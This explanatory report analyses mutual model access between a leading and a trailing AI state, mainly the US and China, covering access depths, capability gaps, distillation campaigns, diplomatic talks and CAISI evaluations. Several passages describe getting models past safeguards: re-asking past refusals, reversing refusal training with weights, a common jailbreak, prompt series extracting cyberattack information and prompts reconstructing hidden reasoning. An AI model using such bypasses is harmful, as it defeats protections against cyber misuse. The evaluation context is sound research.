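# Unequal value of mutual model access between a leading and a trailing AI state

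## What an exchange of model access between rival states would involve

In an exchange of model access, two states let each other's evaluators examine their artificial intelligence (AI) models. A model is the trained program underneath a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, and an evaluator probes it to find out what it can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network. Some governments already employ evaluators, at bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

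Rival states might want access to each other's models for assurance, meaning justified confidence that the other side's models are no more dangerous, and its programme no further ahead, than it says. Usually one rival, the leader, has developers with more capable models, and the other, the trailer, is some distance behind. These terms describe only capability, not which state is right or builds safer systems. The United States and China are the main real pair, with the United States ahead. As of early December 2026, the two governments had announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents but no exchange of model access, so most of what anyone can say about mutual access between them is inferred from tests that governments already run and from what the two sides have asked for and refused.

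Before any testing, the two governments would have to decide whether evaluators see only released models or also those still in development, how many questions they may ask, whether they may take the answers home, and who reads the results. The most consequential choice is how much of the model's internal workings the evaluators may examine.

### Three depths of access

With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to a model and sees only its outputs. This is enough to score a typical test, which asks the model to find and exploit the flaw in a piece of software and records whether it succeeds. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested each model on 70 short hacking problems, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each.

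Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as output probabilities, documentation or the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes before it acts. One test in the same AISI study shows why an evaluator might want this information. In the test, an attacker must cross a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the record of steps alone whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry a long plan through. A reasoning trace could help to distinguish these two weaknesses, which have different implications for how dangerous the next version will be.

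White-box access gives an evaluator the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour, and lets them examine the activity inside the model as it runs. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, so a black-box tester who meets a refusal may not know whether the model is unwilling or unable to comply. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again. An evaluator with the weights has a more reliable method. AISI notes that refusal training is often easy to reverse with white-box access, and the evaluator can then measure the model's underlying ability.

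Anyone who obtains a model's weights has a working copy of the model. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models for anyone to download, run and modify, while closed-weight models stay on the developer's computers and users reach them through an interface the developer controls. A government therefore needs no treaty to examine a rival's open-weight model at any depth. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the results.

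### Equal terms and equal value

If the leading and trailing states each get 10,000 black-box test queries on the other's best model, in the same month and under the same rules, the terms are equal. But the exchange has equal value only if each side gains as much as it gives.

Suppose both teams bring the same 1,000 hard problems in software security and try each one ten times, which uses up the 10,000 queries. The leader's model solves 600 problems and the trailer's model solves 400, including 350 that both can solve. The trailer's team gains 250 worked solutions that its own country's best model could not produce, while the leader's team gains 50. If the agreement lets evaluators keep the answers, the trailer may also train its own models on them, a practice called distillation, which is mainly useful when the answers come from a stronger model.

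Counting solutions leaves out assurance about the rival's capabilities. Here the same 10,000 queries could favour either side, depending on what each knew beforehand. If the trailer's best model is open-weight, the leader's evaluators can already run as many queries on it as they are willing to pay for, so 10,000 more would add almost nothing. If the trailer keeps its best model secret, the queries could show the leader how close behind its rival is, which may matter more to it than worked solutions. The trailer would learn first-hand how capable the leader's model is, instead of relying on the developer's announcements and other people's evaluations.

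The cost of hosting tests would also differ between the two states. At advertised prices, AISI put one long run on its simulated networks at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, but if each state hosted the other's tests for free, the leader would probably give away more computing for the same number of queries.

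### Who leads, and by how much

The closed-weight models at the top of AISI's tests come from American firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and the open-weight models it chose as candidates for the open-weight lead came from two Chinese firms, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The gap between closed and open models is therefore a rough proxy for the gap between the two countries, though a Chinese developer can also keep its weights private and an American one can publish them.

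Analysts usually give the gap in months, and they get the number by subtraction. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it as

gap = D − T

where D is the date on which a developer released an open model with a score of S, and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored S or more. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of difficult tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had matched that 3.4 months before, so the gap was 3.4 months. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already stood at 60. The months thus record how long ago the leader passed the point where the trailer now stands. How long the trailer will need to reach the leader's present position is another matter, and a country that took a year to climb the next nine points would still have shown a gap of 3.4 months on the day of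 release.

The table compares AISI's figures with those from two other sources. *Open-weight models* is a running collection from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, a May 2026 report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, gives the private estimates of American officials.

| Source and date | What the estimate compares | Gap |
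|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general capability | About 3 months |
| La Nación, May 2026, citing US officials | Best Chinese and best US models | About 6 months for years; possibly 9 to 12 months since Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months; 6 to 10 months for open models of January to September 2025 |
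| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Open models trailed by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's own index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart, in August 2025 and April 2026. This makes the gap look wider than the four-month estimate does. One likely reason is that the best models improve in jumps, so a trailing developer can match the model that led four months ago and still be far behind the newest one.

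AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. On the short hacking problems, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like the strongest models of four months earlier. On the simulated networks it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old, though AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than problems. The October figure from Epoch AI is the newest, but it is weak evidence that the gap on cyber tasks has begun to widen again, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. The officials' figure of nine months to a year is the largest in the table and the hardest to check, since it comes from unnamed people who gave no method. Other US officials in the same report were more cautious and recalled how quickly China had caught up before.

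All the measured figures come from models that testers could access, but a treaty would presumably matter most for those they could not. Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly because it was skilled at finding software flaws. The model's successor, Mythos 5, went to some "trusted partners" in June after the US government gave permission, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Comparing only models on general sale omits such systems and understates the leader's advantage. AISI did test Mythos Preview, and counts it and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. The institute warns that its figure of 4 to 7 months does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

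Secrecy can also make the gap look larger than it is, because a Chinese laboratory or military programme may hold a stronger model than any the country's firms have published. This could become more likely. According to La Nación, people in the industry have been urging China to stop publishing the weights of its most powerful models, for fear of what hackers would do with them. If China did so, outsiders would lose much of the evidence behind present estimates.

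The size of the measured gap also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Both showed the same trend, but the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The analysis also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers may rent Chinese models from third-party hosts, and a host that serves a degraded version makes the model look weaker than it is. On the hardest material the American lead does look large. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American test but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at turning flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks.

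### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China began official talks on AI on 14 May 2024, with a meeting that produced no major substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

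The agreement became firmer in September, when Xi came to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) printed the White House and Chinese State Council statements side by side, and they are nearly identical. The two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November (the American text) or in November (the Chinese one), and would set up a bilateral channel for incidents. The main difference is the forum's name. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred word for the technology, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue.

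Neither text mentions access to models. The incident channel, which some compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, would carry news of something that had already gone wrong. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts in the article thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

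Testing came up most directly on 10 November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in prepared remarks that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" at an upcoming meeting. His remarks appear in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Two governments could exchange test methods without giving each other access to their models. A method is something like a set of problems, a scoring rule and advice on how many attempts a model should get. Each government would then run the tests on its own country's models, with no duty to share the results. American evaluators would learn how Chinese evaluators work, but nothing directly about what the newest Chinese model can do. Shared methods might still help the two states move toward exchanging access, because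 teams that score models the same way would find it easier to believe each other's results, but Bessent's remarks don't commit either state to doing so.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for more coordination on safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of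 military AI*.

In September the two governments agreed to establish the incident channel, but by the Shenzhen meeting the plan had become, if anything, less definite. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to "explore" a notification mechanism of unclear scope. The next chance for a firmer agreement is the Group of 20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump is expected to meet Xi again, as Hindustan Times' *Trump says Putin unlikely to attend Florida G20* reported in early December.

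### The one reported request for access

The official talks have avoided the subject of model access, but one request for it has become public. The New York Times reported it on 12 May 2026, according to *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), a same-day summary in the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times (自由時報). La Nación carried a fuller account. In April, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, held a meeting in Singapore for American and Chinese experts. Outside the formal sessions, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials to change the company's position and give Beijing access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic refused.

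The request was unofficial, but US officials told reporters that Beijing had almost certainly approved and directed the message. Diplomats often use such conversations to test an idea before proposing it formally. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said he was not familiar with the exchange. The account comes entirely from people who had heard about the conversation, and Anthropic declined to discuss it. White House National Security Council officials were alarmed when they learned of the conversation, and some in the administration saw it as a further sign that Beijing would try every route to the strongest American model.

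Chinese officials argued that China needed wider access to Mythos Preview to protect its critical infrastructure. The model can find unknown flaws in software, and Anthropic had given it to the US government and more than 40 companies and organisations so that they could repair their systems first. China was asking to use the model, which goes well beyond testing it for danger, and the reports mention no Chinese model on offer in return. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a reciprocal offer. It is better evidence that demand for access comes from the trailing state, since China made the request.

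The models belong to companies, so the two governments could not simply trade them. Anthropic had its own policy towards China, which it tightened in September 2025 to shut out overseas firms that might be under Chinese control. Yet the company's consent would probably not have been enough. When Anthropic later wanted to give Mythos 5 to its trusted partners, the permission came in a letter from the US Commerce Department, CNA reported.

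## What a trailing state could take from the leader's model

Chinese officials who argued for access to Mythos Preview wanted to use it, but a trailing state could gain more than use from a test. Its developers might copy some of the model's abilities by distillation. Its engineers might learn how the leader's developer designed and trained the model. Its planners might learn that some capability exists and is worth pursuing. Governments have reason to care about all three. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a leading state may refuse to cooperate because the work could improve a rival's capabilities relative to its own.

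The table shows what each depth of access would probably yield, based on how models work. The white-box column assumes that the evaluators work on the leader's premises and leave without the weights, because with a copy they would have little need to distil the model.

| What passes to the trailer | Black-box access | Grey-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model during the test | Answers to whatever the evaluators ask, except where the model refuses | The same, with reasoning that shows how the model reached an answer | The same, with few refusals if the evaluators may retrain the model |
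| Abilities copied by distillation | Text to train on, useful mainly in large amounts | More training value per query, from output probabilities and reasoning traces | The same as grey-box, plus the model's internal activity as a further training signal |
| Knowledge of technique | Hints from the speed, length and style of answers | Whatever the documentation and reasoning traces give away | The architecture in full; training data and methods only by inference |
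| Knowledge that a capability exists | Nearly all of it | Nearly all of it, with more certainty that the result is genuine | The same as grey-box |

### How distillation works

To distil a rival's stronger model (the teacher), a developer sends it a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

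The depth of access affects how much the student learns from each answer. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and before each it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the strict form of distillation, training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = − Σ p(w) × log q(w)

where the sum runs over every possible next token w, p(w) is the teacher's probability for it and q(w) is the student's. Suppose the teacher is explaining where a program's flaw lies, and gives "parser" a probability of 60% and "decoder" 30%. With the probabilities, the student learns that "decoder" was a serious candidate. With black-box access the developer sees only the word the teacher wrote, and the loss shrinks to −log q("parser"). Most of what people now call distillation is this weaker, text-only kind, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026)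 points out.

A developer can still improve a model a lot by training it only on text from a stronger one. DeepSeek trained a small model (the "student") on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model, and the student's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The student's size limits the gain. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek's R1 at 79.8% on AIME, a competition mathematics test, compared with 72.6% for a student with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 28.9% for one with 1.5 billion.

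Reasoning traces are the most valuable text to collect, because reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop and the traces show its steps, as Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* explains. American developers therefore tend to hide the traces. Google probably stopped showing users the traces of its Gemini models because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. An evaluator with grey-box access would see the traces that ordinary customers no longer can.

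Even if a developer hides its model's reasoning trace, users can ask the model for a substitute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades to train its own model by trial and error.

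### The accusations and the reply

In February 2026, Anthropic published the first detailed counts, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to two US senators on 10 June, it accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*). By September, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages collected by five Chinese firms in five months.

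On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies wrote that distillation was the core of the firms' development strategy. The firms allegedly reached the models through resellers that hid where the requests came from. By mid-2026 Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

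China rejected the accusation as "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the accusation as a policy tool that Washington has used to align Congress and the executive branch on AI.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That would be good evidence that the firms used Claude heavily, but only Anthropic and its partners hold the data, and Anthropic competes with these firms and campaigns for tighter chip export controls. It does seem to believe its own claims, since Hindustan Times reported that the company's new defences against distillation might cost it 5 to 7% of revenue.

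The agencies' account is weak on dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 only in August of that year. GPT-5's answers could at most have gone into later revisions of DeepSeek's models. The agencies also say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was still Anthropic's newest model in mid-June 2026 and Kimi K3 appeared in July, so Moonshot had only weeks to use the data. That is possible, since Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release, but the timing suggests that the data was added late in Kimi K3's training and was not central to it.

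### How much distillation helped

Counts of accounts and messages show effort, and say little about how much better the students became. Independent estimates exist, but they are rough.

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai's parent) combined. Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in computing power by a factor of several but doesn't eliminate it. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, an openly documented model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3's developers also used methods other than distillation, so the sixfold saving is an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

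Other analysts estimate the effect in months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told Hindustan Times that the gap, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. That would make distillation worth roughly three to six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, puts China 6 to 7 months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese firms could not follow American firms closely. But that seven-month difference covers every benefit of following, including methods that American firms have already proven, specialised training data and stolen secrets. Distillation alone would therefore be worth less than seven months, but ChinaTalk doesn't estimate it separately.

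Some researchers think the role of distillation in Chinese AI progress is overstated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, an essay of June 2026, accepts that a frontier model's output gives a student model a good start in reasoning, but denies that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress or that cutting it off would slow Chinese laboratories much. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that Kimi K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone" (quoted in The Decoder, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, found other researchers who saw no evidence for the distillation claim. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, acknowledged in April that foreign actors who distil American models cannot replicate their full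 capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

A better test would be to cut off the supply of American output and see how far Chinese models fall behind. Something like that began in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. The gap between the best Chinese and American models on the Artificial Analysis index then seemed to widen, from nine points in the comparison with GLM-5.2 above to 18 by November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But Artificial Analysis had changed its method between the two comparisons, and the United States had made it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips abroad. Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases because it lacked chips. No one can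 yet say how much of the widening is due to reduced distillation, and a model released in November may have learned from data collected before the crackdown.

On this evidence, distillation probably saves the Chinese laboratories a few months. The agencies describe it as the core of the firms' strategy, which is more than the public evidence supports.

### Queries in a test and in a campaign

These campaigns sent many more queries than a treaty evaluator would. No public source gives the number of queries a full capability evaluation takes, so the table assumes 10,000, as in the earlier example.

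| Reported campaign | Exchanges | Multiple of a 10,000-query test |
|---|---|---|
| Against Google's Gemini | 100,000 | 10 |
| DeepSeek against Claude | Over 150,000 | 15 |
| Moonshot AI against Claude | Over 3.4 million | 340 |
| MiniMax against Claude | Over 13 million | 1,300 |
| Alibaba against Claude | Over 28.8 million | 2,880 |
| Five Chinese firms against Claude, over five months | Over 180 million | 18,000 |

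Google reported the Gemini figure, and Lawfare repeated it. Financial Express' *28.8 mn Claude interactions, 25,000 accounts* reported that the Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026. The campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day over those 45 days, so it used the equivalent of the whole test allowance about every 22 minutes.

Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. At the same length, 10,000 test answers would total 50 million tokens, just over 1% of that. Epoch AI also estimated that MiniMax may have taken 100 billion tokens from Claude, 2,000 times the test's total. This estimate assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange and is hard to reconcile with the agencies' count of only "billions" across all six firms. Even if it is ten times too high, MiniMax took 200 times the test's total.

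The comparison is less lopsided for tests in which a model works through a long task. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking problems, or 350 attempts in all. In each attempt the model may send dozens or hundreds of messages as it runs commands and reads the results. If an attempt took 100 exchanges, the full set would take 35,000, and ten test suites of that size would take 350,000, more than twice DeepSeek's reported total. A cap of 10,000 exchanges would cover only 20 of AISI's problems at five attempts each. The leader might have to allow more exchanges than it would like if it wanted the trailer's evaluators to learn anything reliable.

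Still, test transcripts are inefficient training material, because evaluators repeat each problem to get a reliable score, and five attempts at one problem teach a student model much less than attempts at five different ones. The 350 attempts would give 350 worked examples on 70 problems, compared with 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Those examples would be long and detailed, though, and a student might pick up some specific hacking skill from them. Epoch AI found that distillation saves much more computing when the developer wants only a narrow ability. Evaluations for dangerous capabilities test a few narrow abilities, so their transcripts would be most useful for teaching the skills the leader most wants to keep to itself.

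A determined evaluator could also get more from each query by asking for training tasks instead of answers to copy. According to Anthropic, some of the campaigns were meant to produce tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. If each answer contained a few such tasks, 10,000 queries would be enough. But the host would probably notice, because a request for training tasks looks nothing like a capability test.

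For a model already on sale, this leakage hardly matters, because the trailer can get far more through resellers. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it doubts that this will last. A cut of that size to the 180 million messages would still leave 1.8 to 18 million every five months, or 180 to 1,800 times the test allowance. A few thousand queries would matter more on a model that the leader has withheld, because the trailer might have no other way to get its output. ChinaTalk argues that if American firms held new models back for six more months, Chinese firms would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. An exchange that covered unreleased models would give them back a small part of that material.

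### Technique, and knowing that something is possible

Techniques can spread without anyone testing the model that uses them. According to Epoch AI, several other laboratories had reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first, o1, in 2024, sometimes using several times less training compute. A small academic team that knew only the broad outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. The team's program scored 80.3% on an accuracy measure on which AlphaFold 2 reached 90.2%.

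An evaluator who reads the documentation of the leader's model might save the trailer some failed experiments, but the trailer would still have to spend perhaps three months training its own model on fewer chips while the leader moves on. Copying also works in both directions, since American laboratories read Chinese laboratories' papers and DeepSeek's work on efficient architectures is public. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas helps firms short of computing power much more than it helps their richer competitors.

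A trailing state could also learn how to improve its models by asking about safety. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety methods make models more capable, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. An evaluator who asks how the leader's developer taught a model to refuse dangerous requests may learn a training method with wider uses. A leader sometimes wants its rival to have a safety method. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The design was simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Few AI training methods are likely to be so easy to share without revealing sensitive information about the models they improve.

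Knowing that something can be done may be worth more than knowing the details. When ChatGPT launched in 2022, DeepSeek was looking for a field in which it could have an impact, and had considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet. A source there thought DeepSeek would otherwise be working on self-driving cars. Liang didn't need to test OpenAI's model to reach his conclusion.

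The trailing state learns little from mutual access about what the leader's models can do when the leader's firms already announce it, as American firms usually do. It learns more when the leader has kept a capability quiet, and then black-box access is nearly as good as any other kind. The trailer's laboratories could learn where to put their effort from the score on a single well-chosen test. A cap on the number of queries would not prevent this, and the leader can't withhold the score without also withholding what the trailer needs to judge how dangerous the model is.

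### A few uses of a strong cyber model

The number of answers also matters little if a few are valuable in themselves. Software flaws are the clearest case. An unknown flaw in a widely used program leaves everyone who runs it vulnerable until the maker repairs it, so a state that finds one can protect its own systems or break into other people's. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for keeping American AI ahead of China's, reports that the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. It also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who said that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

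Suppose a trailing state's evaluators spent their 10,000 queries looking for flaws in real software they wanted to break into. At 100 queries per attempt, with one attempt in 20 finding an unknown flaw, they would find five. The 50 million tokens they could save from those queries would be a negligible amount of training data, but five usable flaws in the right programs could be very useful to an intelligence service.

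An honest test of the leader's model does not reveal flaws in anyone's real systems, because evaluators usually give the model problems whose answers they already know, such as code with planted flaws. But an evaluator could slip real code in among the test problems, and the host might not recognise it, particularly if it came from private software. This would also be risky for the evaluator, since the host could read the queries and see which systems the rival was interested in.

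In June 2026 the US government showed how seriously it takes a small number of uses, including cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had used a series of prompts to get cyberattack information from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had trained or set up to withhold it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on a Thursday, and by Friday evening the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the model underneath it, to any foreign national. The order covered non-citizens inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, described the order as the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide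 public use.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials the bypass was narrow and did not defeat the model's safeguards in general. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Semafor, a news site, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the bypass, but it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to the model with the company. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the order "cartoonish".

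The episode is therefore good evidence of what American officials fear but not of what a few prompts can do. No one has shown publicly that the information was useful to an attacker, or that anyone in China obtained it. The government acted on the possibility, even though this cut off allies and paying customers. The government was reacting to a bypass of the safeguards, whereas evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities would want those safeguards lifted from the start.

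Chinese evaluators would also be foreign nationals, so an order like the one in June would bar them. A treaty would need an explicit exemption, which the administration would have to grant for the models it considers most dangerous. One official told Axios that any future model with capabilities beyond Mythos's would have to go through the government before release.

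## What a leading state learns from the trailing state's model

As the earlier example of 10,000 queries suggested, American evaluators who tested a weaker Chinese model would find few answers worth copying. But they could measure the gap between the two countries' models, notice early if China was catching up, and find out how easily hackers might use Chinese models against American companies. They might also learn ways to build a good model with less computing power.

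Former American officials make a similar case for talking to China at all. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports remarks by Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, at an Asia Society event in July 2026. Chu said dialogue was "how we get visibility into where China is going" and asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was speaking about diplomatic talks, where officials choose what to say. It is harder to control what a model reveals, so her argument should apply more strongly to testing a model, provided Americans can't already download it.

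A leading state would want access to the trailing state's model mainly to avoid being surprised. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that neither government has much reason to disclose its progress or its difficulties, so outsiders rarely know where the competition stands until some event reveals it. Its example is DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, which showed that the gap was much narrower than many Americans had expected. An exchange that covered unreleased models might have given Washington some warning.

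### What CAISI learned without permission

The US government already learns a good deal about Chinese models through CAISI, which President Trump's AI Action Plan directs to evaluate them. The table summarises four of CAISI's published tests, the last done jointly with AISI. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its safeguards.

| Models and date | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
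| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1 | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Similar to GPT-5, about 8 months older | Outside the scope of the test |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall (6 months older) and Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks (4 months older) | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of 10 tasks that involved building an attack |
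| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the best US models | Did not stop the model from attempting attacks |

For most of this work, CAISI needed nothing from the developers. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers without sending any queries to Z.ai.

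The comparisons in months come from a method that examiners use to mark students. CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The method finds the abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better, so it should have a 93% chance on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. GPT-5 was the American model closest to V4 Pro on this scale, which is the basis for the eight-month figure.

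Much of what CAISI added came from private tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, the scores were 44% and 60%. The tests DeepSeek chose had put V4 Pro roughly level with American models only about two months old, though the company conceded a lag of 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Even so, American evaluators corrected a rival developer's account by several months without its help.

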